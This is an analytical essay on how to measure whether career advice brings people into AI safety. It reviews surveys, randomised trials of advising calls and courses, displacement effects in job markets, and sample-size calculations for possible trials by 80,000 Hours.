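### Small surveys that start from AI safety

A few people have asked those in or near AI safety what influenced their careers. An interviewer working with the organisation Nonlinear talked to eleven researchers for *How to become an AI safety researcher*. Three said that writing by 80,000 Hours had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. All eleven were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one.

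Three out of eleven is 27%. Even if the interviewer had picked the eleven at random, the share among all AI safety researchers could be anywhere from 6% to 61%. The sample wasn't random, and the article includes a warning about survivorship bias. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode about two people's routes into the field inspired the project, so the interviewer may also have been more likely to know researchers who followed 80,000 Hours.

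The individual histories are more useful than the count. Scott Emmons already wanted to do academic research, and Bostrom's book and 80,000 Hours' articles turned that interest towards AI safety. Ethan Perez was looking for a good use for his mathematics and programming when he came across 80,000 Hours' suggestion that machine learning research could do a lot of good. He tried it, liked it and started a doctorate, then moved further towards safety after reading a paper on the subject. 80,000 Hours would be an obvious answer if a survey asked Perez what got him into machine learning, but he might name the paper if it asked what got him into AI safety.

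Dan Hendrycks got his career advice from one person, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy. Stern suggested that he go into AI during Hendrycks's first year at university, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in trading. Justin Shovelain was reading about AI risk on a mailing list around 2003, about eight years before 80,000 Hours was founded.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises two surveys that asked people near the start of the path into AI safety what they needed or planned. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people trying to enter the field, asked respondents what would help them. Those from industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics were more interested in reading lists and project ideas. One of the survey's organisers said that most respondents were new to the organisation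 and that about half had probably come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. This corrected the analysis, which had at first described them as people the organisation had already worked with.

The same organiser recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help without knowing it already existed. She couldn't remember the figure but put it between 20% and 70%. Even 20% would be a good argument for career advice, because an adviser can fix that problem in a few minutes by sending a link. The figure doesn't show how many of these people went on to use the help, or would have found it by themselves a month later.

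The other survey covered 61 people connected with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. These answers describe only what respondents intended to do. An organiser of AI safety research competitions also mentioned surveying 70 people about which arguments had convinced them to take AI risk seriously. That survey sounds closer to the question of influence, but the organiser offered to share the results only privately.

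All of these people were already interested in AI safety. In interviews with nearly 100 AI researchers, Vael Gates found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Those interviews are several years old, and the share must be much higher now. But a survey of the AI safety field still leaves out many capable people, including those who might have joined if someone had told them about it.

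### What recent surveys of fellows ask

Fellowships now survey their participants regularly, mostly about the fellowship itself. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni, who tended to be its more engaged and successful ones. The benefit they most often credited to MATS was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that alumni credited it with connections and credentials more often than with skills, but this is true only if the answers about CVs, connections and references are added together, which may count the same person several times.

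The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* gives 2026 results from a programme that teaches technical skills for AI safety. Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. They were already fairly confident when they started, so most of their confidence came from earlier influences, which the programme did not report.

An older survey, given at the start of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, asked participants a better question: what would they most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist? According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% would have been doing alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% would have been working at a technology company on something else. Asking at the start avoids hindsight, but the answers cover only one winter and some were uncertain. One participant expected to be a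 research engineer at an AI company but added that this might not have been realistic.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni and lists questions that others could use it to answer. Most are simple, such as how many alumni still work in AI safety after a few years. Another is what share of alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship. The author calls this share the "Golden Egg" and acknowledges having no method for finding it.

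Asking people how they first came to AI safety is much easier, and MATS is well placed to do it. If it asked every applicant and published the answers, the results would cover many people who never get in, since it made only about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme.

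## Randomised trials and comparison groups

Suppose an advising service has room for 50 of its next 100 suitable applicants, picks the 50 by lottery and tracks the careers of all 100. The two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the offer of a call or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

The evaluator has to keep everyone in their original group, including people who never turn up for their call, because those people are probably less keen than the rest. The trial measures only what a call adds to the articles, courses and friends that both groups have anyway.

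Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of career advice in AI safety. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2014 that it might run a trial of its coaching, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

A trial of advice given by AI shows why a comparison group matters. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because career advice can be useful without making anyone happier within a few weeks. But without a comparison group, the 75% figure would have made the advice look successful. 80,000 Hours' finding that 76% of the people it advised changed their plans for the better has no comparison group.

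### A one-hour call and a nine-week course

The closest evidence comes from two trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals. The participants applied in roughly the second half of 2020. One trial tested a call of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help in writing a career plan. The charity registered both trials in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most flattering results afterwards. It invited a random half of the applicants and emailed the others to apologise that it could not offer them the service.

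| | Advising call | Online course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Turned away | 66 | 160 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course; 42 finished it |

Six months after applying, people in both groups answered questions about their attitudes, career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they expected to do. The call raised the average score for career-related behaviour by 1.05 points, mostly because about one more person in ten took each of several actions, such as starting a role that they thought would help animals or joining a directory of advocates. The call also raised people's own estimates of their future impact by an average of 0.48 points, equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale.

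The course raised the score for career plans by 0.67 points. This is equivalent to about one extra person in five reporting a small change to their long-term plans, or one in ten reporting a large change. Calls seemed to change plans by a similar amount, but the effect was not statistically significant. Neither service had much effect on attitudes. The charity had predicted better results but still found these impressive. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, the effects were about the same size, but none was statistically significant.

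The groups were too small to conclude much more. Suppose 30% of the people invited to a call started a new role, compared with 20% of those turned away. Even if everyone had answered the survey, the 95% confidence interval for that ten-point gap would run from about −5 to +25 points.

The most serious problem with the trials is that not everyone answered the follow-up. David Reinstein, who had given the charity feedback on its work, pointed out in a comment that a large share of each group dropped out, with a higher share among the people turned away than among those invited. He also recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways the services could not have caused. The groups were therefore no longer alike at the follow-up, as random assignment had made them at the start.

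Reinstein suggested calculating how far the dropouts could have distorted the result. Suppose each group starts with 100 people. In the invited group, 80 respond and 40 of them (50%) report a new plan. In the control group, 60 respond and 24 of them (40%) report one. The apparent effect is ten points, but the invited group has 20 extra respondents. If all 20 had new plans, removing them leaves 20 out of 60 (33%), and if none did, it leaves 40 out of 60 (67%). So the effect on people who would have answered in either group could be anywhere from −7 to +27 points, before allowing for chance.

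Other biases are possible. People who had enjoyed a friendly call might have exaggerated their progress to please the adviser. The apology email might have discouraged some of the people who received it, which would make the services look better than they were. It might also have led some of them to look for help elsewhere, which would have the opposite effect.

The charity also looked up applicants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoids problems with dropout and people wanting to please, and the charity thought the results looked promising. But it described its comparison of old and new roles as subjective, and most people hadn't had enough time to act on a new plan. Reinstein recommended repeating the check later, with a rater who didn't know which group each person was in.

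I therefore don't think the trials show that either service works. Their results make a very large effect on careers unlikely, and fit a modest benefit somewhat better than no benefit.

### From animal advocacy to AI safety

The calls in the trial were much like those that people interested in AI safety get, so the results are relevant to whether an hour's conversation can change what someone does next. The size of the effect could easily differ, because the charity gave calls to a random half of everyone who applied, while 80,000 Hours picks about one applicant in seven. The applicants it picks probably include more people who would succeed without help, and perhaps more who can use a good introduction.

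The two job markets also differ. Many roles in animal charities are open to people with general experience in fundraising or management, but someone who wants to do technical AI safety research may need years of training first, most of which a six-month follow-up would miss. People who don't get a call about AI safety can also turn to many more courses and fellowships than animal advocates could in 2020, which should narrow the gap between them and the people who do get a call.

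### Placements adjusted for what would have happened anyway

After the trials, the charity began measuring its impact in "importance- and counterfactual-adjusted placements", or ICAPs. One ICAP is roughly the value of a top candidate appearing out of nowhere and taking an average job at an effective animal charity. According to Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program 1 achievements*, the charity roughly inferred the course's 2021 score from the trial and has used interviews since 2022.

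Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers* describes the later method. Staff check LinkedIn every quarter for past users' new jobs and survey those users once a year. They then interview the people who found jobs, and two people score how much the charity contributed and how important each job is. The interviewers also ask whether the person saw the same vacancy anywhere else. One law graduate had found hers on the charity's job board, and saw a contact share it only after she had been through the interviews and tests.

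From 2019 to late 2023, the charity counted 85 placements, which these adjustments reduced to 39.9 ICAPs. The course's 31.9 placements came to only 8.4 ICAPs, while the calls' 22.1 placements came to 14.6.

From the trial, the charity estimated that calls were about half as cost-effective as the course. On the later figures, an ICAP cost $3,056 from calls and $6,335 from the course, so calls looked twice as cost-effective. The calls may really have improved, since by then the charity was reserving them for very promising people and trying them in groups. But people may also credit a conversation more readily than online lessons, and those promising people were more likely to get jobs anyway. The interviews can't separate these explanations because they have no control group.

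The charity values an ICAP at $37,500, assuming that the person is 10% better than the next candidate and stays for 7.5 years at $50,000 a year. Its average cost per ICAP across all programmes was $17,644, so the charity breaks even if the person is about 5% better. Charity Entrepreneurship, which was not wholly independent because it had helped to launch the charity in 2019, judged the method rigorous but wanted clearer scoring rules and stronger evidence for the assumptions.

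### What counselling trials usually measure

Psychologists have run many controlled studies of ordinary career counselling. *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of such studies. People who received help scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than people who didn't, on measures such as how decided they were about a career and how confident they felt choosing one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who got help scored higher than about 63% of those who got none.

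This is fairly good evidence that counselling helps people make up their minds. It is much weaker evidence that advice changes careers, since counselling can make someone more certain of a career they already had in mind. *A systematic review on career interventions for high school students* found few studies that followed people up, and those gave little evidence that the benefits lasted. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) combined 14 studies with 1,721 participants. It also looked at psychological outcomes, and some of the studies were not proper experiments.

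### When helping some job seekers harms others

A trial can show that advised people get more jobs even if the total number of jobs stays the same. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested this in France, where the government was paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for months. The agencies' caseworkers had about 30 clients each instead of the usual 120. They helped people write CVs, find vacancies and prepare for interviews.

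The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers in each area who would be offered a place at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offers. This gave them two comparison groups: job seekers in programme areas who weren't offered a place, and those in areas where nobody was offered one.

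Preliminary figures from Crépon and colleagues, presented in 2012, show why it is useful to have comparison groups both inside and outside the areas where a programme runs. Among unemployed men, those offered the programme were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job than men in the same area who were not offered it. But the men who were not offered it were 3.9 points less likely to have a lasting job than men in areas without the programme, where the rate was 17.2%. So men offered the programme were probably only 1.2 points more likely to have a lasting job than if there had been no programme, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +4 points. A trial in a single town would have found the 5.1-point difference but not the harm to men who were not offered the programme.

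The researchers found no such harm among women, and estimated that the programme created about twice as many jobs as it took from other people. But the gains faded, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. *Job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, adds that the harm was greatest where many eligible people competed for few jobs.

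Parts of AI safety fit that description. More than 2,000 people applied for about 120 places at MATS in the summer of 2026. With that many applicants, advice can change who gets in but has little effect on how many do. Advice should do less harm to other applicants where employers struggle to fill posts.

The French design would be hard to repeat in AI safety. French graduates mostly compete within their own region, so the researchers could leave some areas untreated, but AI safety organisations often recruit worldwide. Most of the people who lost jobs to advised applicants would be outside the trial, so researchers would not count them.

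### How many people a trial would need

The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the share who enter the field without the offer of a call and *p*₁ is the share who enter with it. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *p*₁ − *p*₀. Because the formula divides by the square of this difference, detecting small effects requires very large trials.

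| Enter without the offer | Enter with the offer | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 3% | 4.5% | about 2,500 |

80,000 Hours held 1,317 calls in 2024, so it could fill a group of 680 in about six months. In 2020, it reports receiving 909 applications and holding 284 calls. At that rate, the same trial would have taken more than two years. A group of 3,800 would still take nearly three years at the 2024 rate. Including the control group, the larger trial would need about 7,600 people, equal to four-fifths of the applications from 2024.

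A rise of five points may be too much to expect. BlueDot estimated that about 6% of the people it accepted onto its 2022 course entered the field because of it, and the course lasted much longer than a call. A rise of two points would still be very valuable, since it would mean two extra people in AI safety for every 100 calls. But a trial with 680 people per group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The result would therefore probably not be statistically significant, and a funder might conclude that the calls didn't work.

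An organisation can run a smaller trial by asking applicants beforehand about their plans, job offers and experience, and adjusting for their answers. If the answers explain a fifth of the variation in who enters the field, the trial needs about a fifth fewer people.

### Designs that could work

The most promising design is a lottery among borderline applicants. 80,000 Hours could accept its strongest applicants as usual, turn down those it clearly couldn't help, and choose at random among the rest. If it gave 500 calls a year this way and had an equally large control group, it would reach 680 people per group in about 16 months. But borderline applicants may rarely enter the field. If only 3% do so without a call, detecting a 50% increase, to 4.5%, would take five years. The result would also be weak evidence about the strongest applicants, who may respond differently.

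Without a lottery, the organisation could compare applicants who scored just above its cut-off for a call with those who scored just below it. If advisers score every application and stick to a fixed cut-off, the two groups should be almost the same. This method changes nothing for applicants and might work with old records. However, it usually needs around three times as many people as a trial, because the evaluator has to separate the effect of the call from the effect of a higher score. It also fails if advisers make exceptions for people they like. 80,000 Hours recently raised its cut-off, so it could also compare people it turned down with similar applicants who got a call a year earlier, but AI and the job market also changed over that year.

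Delaying calls is easier on applicants than refusing them, since everyone gets one in the end. Half the applicants could get a call immediately and the other half after six months. The comparison ends when the second group gets its calls, and most job changes take longer than six months. This design can therefore show whether calls lead people to apply for more jobs and courses, but not whether more of them end up in AI safety.

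80,000 Hours could randomise invitations to promising people who haven't applied. It could list twice as many people as it needs and write to a random half. Nobody would be rejected, and the trial would cover the people it most wants to influence. However, many may not reply. In a British trial of online prompts meant to get young people to use career support, the Social Mobility Commission (2023) found that only 32% took up a motivational activity on one website and 10% on another, with little evidence of any benefit.

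Low uptake greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a call raises someone's chance of entering the field from 10% to 15%, but only 32% of the people invited have one. The invitation then raises the average chance by 1.6 points, and the trial needs about 5,900 people per group, compared with 680 if everyone invited had a call. At 10% uptake, it needs about 58,000 per group.

AI advisers could make such large samples affordable. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI uplift for careers* introduced an AI adviser that anybody can use without applying. The organisation turns down about 8,000 applications a year and could send a random half of those applicants a personal invitation to use the adviser. If 3% of the applicants would enter AI safety anyway and about a third of those invited accepted, the trial could detect an effect only if the adviser more than doubled its users'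 chances of entering the field. That would be a large effect for a chatbot, and some of the control group would find the adviser by themselves. But the trial would cost very little and could add participants each year.

Whichever design it chose, the organisation should not rely on a survey that disappointed applicants have little reason to answer. It could ask everyone for their LinkedIn page when they apply, then have someone who doesn't know who got a call check what jobs the applicants have two years later. Reinstein also suggested paying people well to answer a follow-up. Paying 1,360 people $100 each would cost $136,000, which is a lot for a small charity but little for an organisation the size of 80,000 Hours.

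### Cost, fairness, delay and rare successes

The usual objection to a trial is that it denies people help. This was a real drawback for Animal Advocacy Careers, which turned away half of its applicants and later gave the trials as one reason it had served so few people. It matters much less for 80,000 Hours, which already turns down most applicants and would hold just as many calls, with a lottery changing only who gets some of them. If staff can't tell which of two borderline applicants would benefit more, they lose nothing by choosing at random, and the applicants seem to have little reason to find that less fair than a guess. The organisation should tell applicants about the lottery when they apply.

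A stronger objection to randomised trials is that they take too long. A trial that started in early 2027 might recruit for a year and report on people's jobs in 2030. By then the advice, the advisers and the jobs would all have changed, perhaps greatly if AI keeps advancing quickly. Measuring people's applications and courses earlier would help, but nobody knows how well those predict careers.

Even a late result could help interpret other evidence. Suppose 15% of the people offered a call enter AI safety, compared with 10% of the control group. The calls then account for a third of the entrants in the first group. If those entrants credit the call with 60% of their decision on average, their estimate is nearly twice the trial's figure. 80,000 Hours could use that ratio to correct its other surveys, including those from years when it ran no trial. The correction would be rough, because people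 might exaggerate more about some services than others, but at present there is no basis for making one.

Rare successes are the hardest problem. If a few people account for most of the value, as 80,000 Hours believes, a trial that counts everyone equally could miss most of that value. Weighting people by their impact doesn't solve this. If two of the 1,360 people in a trial were going to have exceptional careers with or without a call, there would be an even chance of both landing in the same group, and that group would then look far more valuable regardless of the calls' effect.

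A trial of realistic size can test whether calls bring more people into the field, but not whether they produce founders of important research groups. For an applicant who looks that promising, 80,000 Hours would do better to skip randomisation, record the applicant's current plans, and then give them the call.
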